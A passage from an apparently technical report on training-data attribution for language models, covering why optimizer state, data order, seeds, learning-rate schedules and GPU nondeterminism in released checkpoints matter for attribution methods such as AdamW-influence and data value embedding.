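Checkpoint-gradient sums are the only analysis in the table above that works with saved weights alone. The others also need the optimizer state from the same step, and according to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), open releases rarely include it.

A weights-only checkpoint from step t lets anyone compute the gradient of any text at that point in training, whether or not the model trained on it. With some training text, they can also estimate the curvature, so such checkpoints provide what TracInCP needs and most of what SOURCE needs.

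A checkpoint's weights alone do not determine the run's next update. At β₁ = 0.9, the current batch supplies only a tenth of Adam's first moment, and earlier batches supply the rest. In the one-weight model, with a learning rate of 0.5 and decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, Adam's first step uses the example 4 and moves θ from 0 to 0.5. The next example is 0, whose gradient pushes θ down, but the first moment still consists mostly of the first example's gradient, so θ moves up to 0.79. If training restarts from the saved weight with empty moments and the same learning rate, the same example moves θ down, from 0.5 to 0.

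Two checkpoints from consecutive steps do reveal the update. Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, rearranges the AdamW rule to get

```
m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) = (θ_t − θ_{t+1}) / η_t − λ · θ_t
```

where λ is the weight decay. This is exact, but it gives only the ratio of the two moments, and public checkpoints are usually hundreds or thousands of steps apart. For those, Ding fits a smooth curve through the saved weights and reads single-step moves off the curve. On 70-million-parameter models with saved moments to check against, and checkpoints 250 to 1,000 steps apart, this recovered 92–94% of one summary quantity, the tendency of the update to lengthen the weight vector. A simple comparison of neighbouring checkpoints recovered 41–51%. The quantity is a total over many weights, so the result does not establish that the curve gives the right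 scaling for each weight, which is what attribution needs.

### How Adam's scaling can reverse a ranking

If a model has two weights with second moments v̂ of 4 and 0.01, Adam divides their gradients by √v̂, which halves the first and multiplies the second by 10. With a test gradient of (1, 0.5), we can compare two training examples.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0.1) | (1, 0.4) |
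| Dot product with the test gradient | 2.05 | 1.2 |
| Gradient after Adam's scaling | (1, 1) | (0.5, 4) |
| Dot product after scaling | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The raw dot product ranks A well above B, but the scaled one ranks B above A. B's gradient on the second weight is small in absolute terms, but it is four times the usual size for that weight, and Adam responds to the relative size. The scaled ranking depends on v̂, which is stored only in the optimizer state and can't be computed from the weights and the two gradients.

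A finer version of the score lets each training example alter the moments too. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, computes the direction Adam would take from the stored m and v if the training example were the whole batch. If the old first moment is zero and the decay rates are 0.9 and 0.95, the scores in the worked example become 0.15 for A and 0.20 for B. B's lead shrinks from two thirds to one third because its large gradient raises the second moment of the second weight from 0.01 to 0.0175.

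### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues sort the errors of trajectory-based attribution into three classes. Config-level error arises when the attribution formula does not match the training procedure, for example by assuming the wrong optimizer, batches or learning rates. Algorithm-level error comes from approximations in the formula, mainly the first-order approximation, which assumes that the effect of removing an example is proportional to how much of its weight is removed. System-level error comes from rounding and from GPU computations that vary between runs. A better formula cannot remove this error because it also affects the retraining runs used as ground truth, but Deng and colleagues found it small compared with the total error.

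Publishing more artifacts mainly reduces config-level error. The largest source of this error is that SGD-influence, TracIn and similar methods assume plain SGD. Removing a training example z from a batch only shifts the next weights under SGD, but under AdamW it also changes the moments, which carry z's effect into later steps. AdamW's update size also isn't proportional to the gradient, because the second moment depends on the gradient's square.

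### Following a deletion through the weights and both moments

AdamW-influence, the method Deng and colleagues propose, subtracts a small fraction of z's gradient from the batch gradient at step τ and tracks how the weights and both moments respond. Writing d for the rate of change as the fraction grows, the calculation for a run that averages gradients over a batch of size b is:

```
dg_τ = −∇ℓ(θ_τ, z) / b                (at step τ)
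dg_t = H_t · dθ_t                     (at every later step)

dm_{t+1} = β₁ · dm_t + (1 − β₁) · dg_t
dv_{t+1} = β₂ · dv_t + 2(1 − β₂) · g_t · dg_t
dθ_{t+1} = (1 − η_t λ) · dθ_t − η_t · [ dm̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − m̂ · dv̂ / (2√v̂ (√v̂ + ε)²) ]
```

All three perturbations are zero before step τ. The deletion first changes the gradient, and the next two lines pass that change into the moments. The last line converts the changes in the moments into a change in the weights. Its second term accounts for the denominator, because a deletion that lowers v makes the next step larger. The shifted weights then change every later gradient through the curvature H_t, while the old changes in m and v fade at the rates β₁ and β₂. The estimated effect is the dot product of the final dθ and the test gradient. Implementations should follow the paper's algorithm, because its separate formula for the first shift in the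 weights omits the factors 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂.

In the one-weight run, the first-order estimate for deleting the 4 is dθ = 0 after the first step, because the length of Adam's first step does not depend on the size of the gradient and the two terms in the bracket cancel. The perturbation remains only in the moments. Actually deleting the 4 would leave θ at 0 instead of 0.5, which a first-order calculation cannot capture. This case is extreme because the example is the entire batch. In a batch of 2,048 sequences, one deletion changes the gradient far less.

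Deng and colleagues run the calculation backwards so that one sweep scores every training example. This takes about three times as much computation as the SGD version. The sweep needs m, v and each example's gradient at every step. To make this practical, they approximate the curvature from the examples' gradients and, for all but the smallest model, use a random subset of the weights. Existing methods compress gradients by randomly mixing the weights together, but Adam scales each weight separately, so mixing would destroy information the method needs.

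### How much the right optimizer helps

To test the scores, Deng and colleagues retrained each model with one example left out, repeating this for 200 examples per image classifier and 50 per language model. They then computed the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing each example. The image classifiers were a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a convolutional network (CNN), both trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). For the language models, they continued pretraining GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on instructions. All runs used AdamW.

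| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| MLP | 10⁻⁴ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| MLP | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| CNN | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| CNN | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| CNN | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
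| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence scored higher than SGD-influence in every row, by 74% to 102% for the two language models. The largest relative gain, 500%, overstates the improvement because it is for the CNN at 10⁻³, where both methods score too low to be much use. A reverse test supports the explanation that the formula has to match the optimizer. When Deng and colleagues trained the MLP with SGD at 10⁻³, SGD-influence scored 0.707 and AdamW-influence scored 0.047.

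These runs were very short. Judging by the batch and dataset sizes, the image models trained for 78 steps, GPT-2 for 48 and Llama for 64, and the remaining error grew quickly with run length. In another GPT-2 test, doubling the training sequences, and so the steps from 48 to 96, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate setting how much error each step adds, with these errors accumulating over the remaining steps. Pretraining runs are far longer than any of these tests, so even a release with every optimizer state would not make full-run scores from this method trustworthy.

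Attribution is much more promising over short windows. On the image models, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when few steps remained, at all three learning rates tested. The share of the error caused by assuming SGD also grew as the learning rate fell and training neared its end. A full-state checkpoint is therefore most useful for studying a short stretch late in a run, when the learning rate has usually decayed.

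In the same paper, Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of each score's error that can help judge how far to extend a window. The estimate needs no retraining, and its rank correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89 on the image models. It uses v̂, so it also requires the optimizer state. When the researchers used the scores to choose training data for the MLP, the best look-ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps, the longest they tried, at 10⁻⁴.

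### Restarting with empty moments

Someone with weights-only checkpoints can still resume training by setting both of Adam's moments to zero, which *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) calls a common workflow. If the step counter also restarts, Adam's bias correction makes the first step move every weight by the full learning rate, in a direction determined by a single batch. Steps in the middle of a run are usually much smaller. For a weight whose gradients are pure noise, the first moment averages out most of the noise, and a typical step at β₁ = 0.9 is about 0.23 times the learning rate, less than a quarter of the restarted run's first step.

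Resetting the moments to zero but keeping the old step counter causes a different problem, because Adam's bias correction has almost no effect late in training. Under Adam's formula, the first step after the reset is then (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate. With β₁ = 0.9, that factor is 3.2 at β₂ = 0.999 but only 0.45 at β₂ = 0.95. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) studied models that periodically drop some weights and bring others back with empty moments, and found sharp spikes in the loss after each change. *LLMTailor* also warns of large spikes or noisy updates when a checkpoint omits the optimizer state.

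*Simple and Scalable Strategies* has the best direct test. It took a 405-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens and continued training it on 40 billion tokens of new text, once with the old optimizer state and once without. The losses differed slightly at first and ended up about the same. But both runs restarted with a learning-rate warmup, in which the first steps are tiny, so the run without the old state had time to rebuild its moment estimates before their absence could do much harm. In another of the paper's experiments, the learning rate stayed constant across the restart, and the loss rose sharply, then recovered immediately.

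Other evidence suggests that the model's quality recovers after the optimizer's moments are discarded. In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026), resetting both moments to zero every 1,000 steps of a 20,000-step run raised a 100-million-parameter model's final validation loss only from 3.155 to 3.161. *MISA* (2025) describes a method that trains a few layers at a time. Discarding the moments whenever the active layers changed had no significant effect on fine-tuning and improved pretraining, for reasons the paper could not explain.

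These experiments compare losses, and two runs with the same loss can have different weights. Restarting with empty moments is therefore a reasonable way to measure how removing some data affects a similar model, provided the control run restarts the same way. It is little help in identifying which documents shaped the released model, because the block rankings in the 100-step windows did not carry over between runs.

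### Rebuilding the moments from recorded batches

m and v are running averages in which older gradients get less weight, so a long enough stretch of recent batches determines both almost completely. The table gives the weight remaining on gradients from before that stretch.

| Recent steps included | First moment, β₁ = 0.9 | Second moment, β₂ = 0.95 | Second moment, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
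| 10 | 35% | 60% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 37% |

If the data order is public, someone could approximate a checkpoint's optimizer state by fetching the batches before it, computing their gradients at the checkpoint's weights, applying the run's gradient clipping and feeding the results through the moment formulas. At β₂ = 0.95, the value OLMo and Amber used, 100 batches are enough to reduce the share of older gradients in the second moment to below 1%. At 0.999, reducing it to 1% would take about 4,600. For OLMo's batch size, 100 batches contain about 420 million tokens. Processing them at the speed of Amber's training run takes around 12 minutes on 224 GPUs, or 45 GPU-hours, a small fraction of the training run's compute.

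The estimate would contain errors because the original run computed each of those gradients at slightly different weights. The checkpoint's weights have also already been trained on the 100 batches, so the recomputed gradients will differ systematically from the ones the run used. The second moment should be less affected, since it records only typical sizes and Adam takes its square root, which turns a 10% error into one of about 5%. The first moment records direction, and Topollai and Choromanska found that randomly skipping its updates disrupted training far more than skipping updates to the second moment. An estimate could be good enough for optimizer-aware scores at a checkpoint, which need only the second moment, but too crude for a faithful restart, which also needs the first moment.

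Replaying the batches forwards from an earlier weights-only checkpoint has the opposite weakness. If the replay starts with empty moments, then after 100 steps the moments consist entirely of gradients from the replay, but the weights have drifted from the original path and nothing corrects the drift. A compromise would be to estimate the missing weights with a curve through the saved checkpoints, as Ding does, and compute each batch's gradient at those estimates.

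In principle, m and v can also be recovered without averaging over old batches, using three consecutive checkpoints and the gradient of the batch between the second and third. The checkpoints give two values of the ratio m̂/(√v̂ + ε) for every weight. With the gradient, these give two equations in two unknowns. Small rounding errors in the weights could make the solution inaccurate.

No published study appears to have tested any of these reconstructions. Anyone with the data order and one full-state checkpoint could easily do so by setting aside the saved moments, rebuilding them and comparing the two versions. The comparison should include attribution scores as well as moments, because a small average error in the moments could still change how individual documents rank.

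Optimizer moments are harder to reconstruct if the run stored them in low precision. Topollai and Choromanska calculate that with β₂ = 0.999 and bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, about 95% of updates to the second moment are too small to change the stored value. The same formula gives about 3% at β₂ = 0.95. When many updates are lost this way, a reconstruction in 32-bit arithmetic would compute the average more accurately than the run did, and so would match the run's actual optimizer state less closely.

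### Training files and files converted for inference

Developers commonly convert the files their training software writes into a format meant for running the model before they publish the weights, and this conversion can discard the optimizer state. In OLMo-core, a training library from the Allen Institute, the *distributed.checkpoint* module saves the model and optimizer state together in its own format. A user can load this checkpoint on a different number of processes from the original run, which helps outside researchers who have fewer GPUs than the developer. The module can also export to safetensors, a format in which many released weights circulate, but safetensors files cannot hold the optimizer state. If a developer publishes only the export, researchers get a weights-only checkpoint, even if the original file contained everything.

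Conversion can also round the weights. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart in bfloat16, 0.000015 apart in the standard 16-bit format and 0.000000002 apart in 32-bit. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, Adam usually moves a weight by less than 0.0001 per step, so most single updates would be lost in a bfloat16 file. This rules out Ding's exact calculation from consecutive checkpoints. Rounding can also shift a weight by as much as a few updates would, so training restarted from the rounded file starts at a different point from the original run, even if Adam's moments are saved exactly.

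Rounding probably does much less harm to gradients computed at a checkpoint, because runs like those of OLMo and Amber already computed their gradients in 16-bit arithmetic. If the released file uses the same 16-bit format, the gradients should be nearly the same.

A conversion may also rename or rearrange the weights. The stored moments must match the weights entry by entry, and OLMo-core lets the user supply a table of old and new names for this purpose. The optimizer's settings also need care, because values missing from the newly created optimizer will not load from the checkpoint, and the documentation warns that this can cause unexpected behaviour. For example, weight decay usually applies to most of the weights but not to biases and normalization parameters, according to *LLMTailor*.

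A converted model that gives the same outputs as the original may still train differently. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, an edit to the weights of a 31-million-parameter model changed its validation loss by less than 0.00007. After 2,500 more training steps, with the optimizer's moments adjusted to match the edit, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was still slightly higher than that of an unedited control, by 0.058.

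### Why early checkpoints should be close together

Weights change fastest early in training, so evenly spaced checkpoints miss more change there than later on. In Ding's 70-million-parameter run, the typical size of a weight was 0.021 at step 250, 0.066 at step 5,000, 0.084 at step 10,000 and 0.087 at step 20,000. About two thirds of the growth after step 250 took place in the first quarter of the run, and less than a twentieth in the second half. These figures only partly measure movement, because weights can change a great deal while their overall scale stays constant. The model was also small and went over the same text many times, so a single-pass run may differ in detail.

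When the weights change quickly, every method that relies on a nearby checkpoint becomes less accurate. An example's gradient at the nearest saved weights is a worse approximation of its gradient at the step that used it, and a curve fitted through the checkpoints must estimate more change between them. Pruthi and colleagues also found that TracIn works best with checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling rapidly, which is another reason to save more checkpoints early in training.

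Researchers can run unrolled attribution over the first steps of training without saved optimizer states. Both moments are zero at step 0, so the initial weights, in full precision, are a complete checkpoint apart from the data position and the random-number state. With the early batches in order and the optimizer's settings, a researcher can re-run these steps with the correct moments and use the early weights-only checkpoints to check that the re-run follows the original run.

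## Data order, random seeds and the learning-rate schedule

Re-running the first steps of training requires the original batches in their original order. A published corpus does not include that order, so even if a developer releases every training document, outsiders cannot tell which step used a given document.

### From documents to batches

*Data Loader Design*, a public document about Stanford's open-source training library Levanter, from the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), shows how many choices go into turning documents into batches. Levanter reads documents from many compressed files, tokenizes them and writes the results into one long store. It takes a fixed number of documents from each file in turn and drops a file from the rotation when it runs out. It then cuts the stored tokens into fixed-length sequences, shuffles the sequences and groups them into batches.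 When a run mixes several datasets, each batch contains a fixed number of sequences from each one.

The number of files, the number of documents per turn, the sequence length and the mixing proportions all affect the result, and none of them appears in the documents. A long document may span dozens of sequences that enter training thousands of steps apart. Its leave-one-out effect is then, to first order, the sum of the effects of its parts.

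Deleting a document to test its effect can also change the rest of the training data. Removing a 700-token document from the corpus and rerunning the loader shifts the later text in that file 700 tokens earlier, so nearly every sequence after it changes. If the total number of sequences also changes, the same seed produces a different shuffle of the whole corpus. It is better to keep the tokens in place and exclude them from the loss, although they still serve as context for other text in the same sequence.

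### Three ways to publish the order

MaxText, Google's open-source training library, includes a loader for the Allen Institute's data. According to its documentation, the full shuffled order of 724 million sequences takes about 5.8 gigabytes, or eight bytes per sequence. The tokenized text would take about 24 terabytes at 8,192 tokens per sequence, the length the documentation treats as typical for OLMo.

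| What the developer publishes | Size for 724 million sequences | What else an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The tokenized sequences in training order | About 24 TB | Batch size |
| A shuffle index | About 5.8 GB | The token files it refers to, the sequence length and the batch size |
| A seed | A few bytes | The token files in the right order, the sequence length, the batch size and the loader's code |

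Publishing the tokenized sequences in training order is the most robust option. Each step's batch is then a block of consecutive rows in the file, so nobody has to run the developer's tokenizer or data loader to recover it. A shuffle index is thousands of times smaller, but its entries are positions in particular token files, so they point to different text if the developer later re-tokenizes the corpus or removes some documents. A seed is enough only if an outsider can repeat the whole calculation that produced the data order from it.

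### What a seed leaves out

MaxText's loader numbers the sequences in the order of a list of token files, then shuffles the numbers. Suppose file A has 10 tokens, file B has 9, and sequences are 4 tokens long. Each file yields two sequences, and the loader drops the leftover tokens. If the seed shuffles the numbers 0 to 3 into the order 2, 0, 3, 1, the other settings affect the run as follows.

| File list and sequence length | Order in which sequences enter training |
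|---|---|
| A then B, length 4 | B1, A1, B2, A2 |
| B then A, length 4 | A1, B1, A2, B2 |
| A then B, length 3 | Six sequences instead of four, so a new shuffle |

The loader guards against such changes with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the sequence length, the tokenizer's name, the number format, and the path and token count of every file in order. According to a comment in the code, a run that resumed after any of these had changed would silently train on different batches. Developers who publish a seed could also publish the fingerprint, so that outsiders can check their reconstruction. The fingerprint covers neither the seed nor the contents of the files. An edit that kept a file's token count the same would not change the fingerprint, so a hash of the contents would be a useful addition.

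A filter can change training without changing the data order. MaxText copies a filter from OLMo-core that detects sequences in which a pattern of up to 13 tokens repeats at least 32 times in a row. The loader keeps these sequences in place but sets their loss to zero. A reconstruction without the filter would compute the wrong gradients, and attribution would give scores to sequences that never changed the model.

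The number of machines that load data can also change which sequences go into each batch. Suppose the shuffled order is 5, 2, 7, 0, 3, 6, 1, 4 and each batch has four sequences. One machine would put 5, 2, 7 and 0 in the first batch. Two machines that take alternate entries from the list would together produce the same batch. If each machine instead takes half of the list, the first batch is 5, 2, 3 and 6. Levanter is designed to produce the same batches on a cluster of any size. A developer whose loader does not do this needs to publish the number of loading machines and how they divided the list.

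A restarted run also needs its position in the data. MaxText's loader can jump to any position, but the person restarting the run has to supply it, normally by multiplying the step number by the batch size. If they leave it at zero, training restarts from the beginning of the shuffled order, which repeats the early sequences and delays all the others. If the batch size changed partway through the run, this calculation gives the wrong position.

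Partial information about the order can still help. Levanter can shuffle data in stretches called eras, finishing one era before it starts the next. A sequence's position in the store then shows which era it was in, even without the seed. With eras of a million sequences and batches of 1,024, this narrows the step at which the model trained on the sequence to a range of about 1,000 steps, which is enough to choose a nearby checkpoint for a checkpoint-gradient score.

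### Seeds for weights, data and dropout

One random seed often controls a training run's initial weights, data shuffling and any dropout. AMD's GPU training guide, *Determinism and reproducibility*, lists a master seed, 1234 by default, that sets both the initial weights and the data order. The extra Pythia runs in *PolyPythias* (2025) also changed both at once, so differences between those runs could come from either.

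A full-precision step-0 checkpoint replaces the seed for the initial weights. It is also safer, because the same seed gives different weights if the initialization code or the random-number generator changes. It doesn't replace the data seed, so the release still needs a record of the shuffle to provide the data order.

Reproducing dropout requires the random-number generator's state at each step, because the seed only fixes its starting state. If a program draws the initial weights and the dropout patterns from the same random stream, someone who loads the step-0 weights without drawing them again will start dropout at the wrong point in the stream. Saving the generator's state with the checkpoint avoids this, though runs without dropout don't need it.

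### Data value embedding

Wang and colleagues built a method that shows in detail why the order matters. Data value embedding splits the leave-one-out formula into the test gradient and a vector E(z) for each training example, which contains everything else. With E(z) in hand for every training example, scoring a new test item takes one gradient and a dot product per example. To compute E(z), Wang and colleagues approximate the curvature of each batch by multiplying each example's gradient by itself, as a matrix, and adding up the results. If g_y is the gradient of example y at the step that used it, this gives:

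```
E(z) = η_τ · [ g_z − Σ over every y in a later batch: (g_y · g_z) · E(y) ]
```

Each E(z) depends only on examples from later batches, so the calculation starts with the last batch, where E(z) is the learning rate times the gradient, and works backwards. It keeps only one matrix, M, the running sum of E(y) times g_y. If the run averages gradients over the batch, the calculation uses the learning rate divided by the batch size throughout.

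The sum in the brackets removes the part of z's contribution that later, similar examples overwrite. If the learning rate is 0.1 and z's gradient has a squared length of 2, one later example with the same gradient reduces E(z) to 80% of its original value, and ten reduce it to 11%. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, which keeps more influence if few later texts cover the subject.

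Two copies of a document can therefore get different scores. The weights also change between the copies, so each copy has a different gradient. In the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.5 and the order 4, 2, 4, the weight goes from 0 to 2, stays at 2 and ends at 3. Deleting the first 4 lowers the final weight by 0.5, and deleting the second lowers it by 1. The influence function would give both copies the same score.

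Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, which they trained for three passes over a collection of Wikipedia text. They tested it on a copy of a training passage about a military video game. After the second and third passes, the identical training passage had the highest score. After the first pass, a passage about war history scored higher, because the model had trained on the identical one during a stretch in which examples have little lasting influence.

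The method needs each example's gradient at the step that used it. Wang and colleagues save compressed gradients during training, which took 171 GB for their 410-million-parameter Pythia run on 1% of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. Recovering these gradients after the run has finished requires repeating it. As a fallback, the paper suggests computing each gradient at the first checkpoint after the example's step and treating the interval between checkpoints as a single update. This still requires knowing the data order well enough to place each example in the right interval.

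### Three phases of influence

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for each of the high, low and rising phases of influence that they found in this Pythia run.

| Phase | Estimated influence | Wang and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, less than 4% of training | Very high | Gradients are large at first and shrink quickly, so later updates do not erase the early ones |
| Early to middle training | Low | Gradients stay at a similar size, and many later examples overwrite what these ones taught |
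| Later training | Rises until the end | Fewer steps remain in which other examples can overwrite these ones |

One experiment tested this by filtering the training data in only some of the phases, selecting examples whose gradients pointed in a similar direction to those of a held-out batch. Filtering in the first and last phases, which together make up less than half of training, improved the model about as much as filtering throughout. Filtering in the first phase alone gave about half that improvement. These results support the general pattern without relying on the attribution formula.

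The estimates themselves are less certain. Wang and colleagues divided each batch's influence by its learning rate, which started near zero and rose over the first 2,000 steps. Deleting one of the very first sequences would therefore change the final model much less than the early peak suggests. The formula also assumes SGD, but the run used AdamW. In tests by Deng and colleagues, SGD-influence scores from the same method did poorly on AdamW-trained models.

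The method does better when the run uses SGD. Wang and colleagues tested it on a small image classifier trained for ten passes over handwritten digits. Its estimates had a rank correlation with retraining of 0.818 when they removed an example from a single pass and 0.682 when they removed it from all ten. In a similar test on another small network, influence function estimates had almost no correlation with retraining.

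### With only a list of the documents

If a developer publishes the documents without their order, nobody can tell which weights and learning rate applied when a sequence entered training, or which batches followed it. A researcher can instead average the sequence's effect over all the steps at which it could have entered. Wang and colleagues show that this average reduces to the ordinary influence function if the weights stay close to their final values throughout training, the curvature stays the same and the learning rate is constant. Pretraining from random weights violates all three assumptions.

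Even an exact average over data orders can be far from an example's effect in the actual run. In the one-weight model, deleting the 4 from the examples 4, 0 and 2 lowers the final weight by 1 on average over the six possible orders. The reduction ranges from 0.5 to 1.75 depending on the order, and is 0.5 for the order 4, 0, 2.

Researchers who know only which documents a model was trained on can still use checkpoint-gradient sums, and can use SOURCE if the run had no distinct stages. They cannot use unrolled attribution, replay the run exactly or retrain from a checkpoint.

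### The learning-rate schedule

As the one-weight model showed, the learning rate affects both the size of an example's push on the weights and how much of that push survives. A common schedule raises the rate steadily for W steps and then lowers it along a cosine curve:

```
η_t = η_max · t / W                                                    for t < W
η_t = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(π · (t − W) / (T − W)))     for t ≥ W
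```

In the Pythia run by Wang and colleagues, the learning rate rose linearly over W = 2,000 warmup steps to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The rate at step 100 was therefore 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and assuming the peak rate would overstate that step's update by a factor of 20. In AdamW, the learning rate also scales the weight decay. With the run's weight decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps at the peak rate would remove about 26% of an earlier shift in the weights, ignoring any effect of curvature.

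T is the planned length of the run, which may differ from its actual length. If a developer plans 100,000 steps with a linear decay to zero and stops at 80,000, the last step uses about a fifth of the peak rate. An outsider who takes 80,000 as the planned length would compute a final rate of zero and the wrong rate for most earlier steps.

### Gradient clipping

Clipping changes the size of some updates in a way that the schedule doesn't show. For a batch gradient g and a length limit c, the program uses:

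```
g_clipped = g · min(1, c / |g|)
```

With plain SGD, clipping a gradient of length 5 to length 1 has the same effect as cutting the learning rate to a fifth for that step. With Adam, clipping reduces the batch's contribution to both moment estimates. An outsider therefore needs each step's gradient length before clipping, which training programs commonly log. Without it, they have to recompute the length from the full batch and the weights at that step.

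Clipping also makes an example's effect depend on the rest of its batch. Suppose the batch gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the limit is 1, so the gradient is clipped to (0.6, 0.8). If z contributed (0.3, 0.4), deleting it leaves (2.7, 3.6), which also clips to (0.6, 0.8), so z had no effect on the update. If z contributed (0.4, −0.3), deleting it leaves (2.6, 4.3), which clips to about (0.52, 0.86). While clipping is active, z changes the update only if its gradient has a component perpendicular to the batch gradient.

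The formula for data value embedding has no term for clipping, although Wang and colleagues clipped the batch gradient to norm 1.0 in their Pythia run. Clipping is most likely to have taken effect in the first 2,000 steps, when they observed large, unstable gradients, so the missing term is another reason to doubt the exact height of the early peak.

### Checking the plan against the log

A configuration file is a weaker record than the training log because it contains only the settings the developer planned before training began. During the run, machines fail, and developers sometimes restart from an earlier checkpoint, skip a batch or lower the learning rate by hand.

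The robotics paper *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) reports that, for about two days, two of its training runs each had two processes continuing from the same checkpoint. Every saved state was a valid continuation of training, but nobody could reproduce those runs exactly from their seeds.

A single restart can shift the data order for the rest of a run. Suppose the loss diverges at step 5,400, and the developer returns to the checkpoint from step 5,000 and skips the 400 batches in between. The new step 5,000 then uses the batch planned for step 5,400, and every later step is also 400 batches ahead of the plan. With batches of 1,024 sequences, an outsider relying on the original plan would misplace each later sequence by 409,600 positions.

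A useful log would record the step number, learning rate, position in the data, gradient norm before clipping and loss at every step, along with each restart. If the loss values are public, outsiders can test a reconstructed data order by loading a checkpoint, computing the loss on the batch that should come next and comparing it with the logged value. The loss on the correct batch should match to several digits, while the loss on a wrong batch would usually differ by the normal variation between batches. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would show roughly where the reconstruction went wrong.

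### Same order, different numbers

Two runs can use identical batches in the same order and still produce different weights, because the sum a computer gets can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) traces much of the variation in GPU results to this property, since a GPU adds many numbers at once and combines them in an order that can change.

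*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds errors in large training runs by comparing two runs bit by bit. The comparison only works if both runs do the same arithmetic, so the paper sets out what has to match.

| Source of variation | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Random choices and data order | Random-number state, dropout, data-loading processes and position in the data |
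| GPU library routines | Deterministic modes, library versions and number formats, with automatic tuning switched off |
| Adding up gradients across GPUs | The method, the grouping of the numbers and the layout of the network between GPUs |
| Faulty code whose result depends on timing | The fault itself, because no setting controls it |

Zhou and colleagues found that, with these settings matched, runs often gave identical results even when they used somewhat different versions of the training code or different training frameworks. The comparisons took place inside ByteDance, the technology company that uses the system, where engineers controlled both runs. An outsider who repeats a released run also needs the original software versions and similar hardware.

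Changing the hardware can change a run's numerical results. According to NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, users of its training toolkit should expect identical results only with the same GPU architecture, library versions and number of GPUs. In *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions*, a training run resumed bit-exactly except when it moved from one type of NVIDIA chip to another and when it moved back. When two types of GPU ran the same model on video frames of robots, 2.5–8% of the action codes it assigned differed.

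### How small differences grow

In a ByteDance training run on about a thousand GPUs, a software bug changed a few numbers in one GPU's calculation at step 3,080. One step later, the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001. The wrong values then spread through the model, and most GPUs held bad data by the time the loss had visibly diverged. A harmless rounding difference enters the calculation in the same way.

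The effect of a small difference between runs depends on when it occurs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded quickly as training continued. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), a change of size 10⁻⁷ early in training could lead to a substantial loss barrier later. A loss barrier is a rise in loss along the straight line between two sets of weights, which suggests that the runs have settled on different solutions. For comparison, rounding a number near 1 to 32-bit floating point can shift it by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸.

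*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) rebuilt the pretraining of a 150-million-parameter language model with exactly the same initial weights and data order, but the re-runs still differed from the released run and from each other.

These results suggest that replaying a run from step 0 is hardest, because rounding differences enter when training is most sensitive to them. A replay from a later checkpoint is more likely to stay close to the original run, but it cannot score data used before that checkpoint.

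### The cost of exact repeatability

Deterministic modes are optional and often slow. AMD's guide distinguishes seeded runs, which fix the random choices with little slowdown, from bitwise-deterministic runs, which also require slower GPU routines. Its configuration for Megatron, a widely used library for training large models, leaves the deterministic mode off by default. PyTorch's documentation describes its fast attention routines as non-deterministic unless the user enforces determinism. One of the settings for doing so only prints a warning and still runs the non-deterministic code.

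Developers training large models have a strong reason to leave determinism off. *DASH*, by Qiang, Chen and colleagues, reports that making the backward pass deterministic in FlashAttention-3, a common implementation of attention, can lower its throughput by up to 37.9%. vLLM's *Reproducibility* lists uninstalling FlashAttention-3 among the steps for a deterministic Megatron run.

If the original run used non-deterministic routines, re-running it with determinism switched on produces a repeatable sequence of states, but not the original one. Even the original developer, with the same machines and a complete log, may be unable to recreate the released weights.

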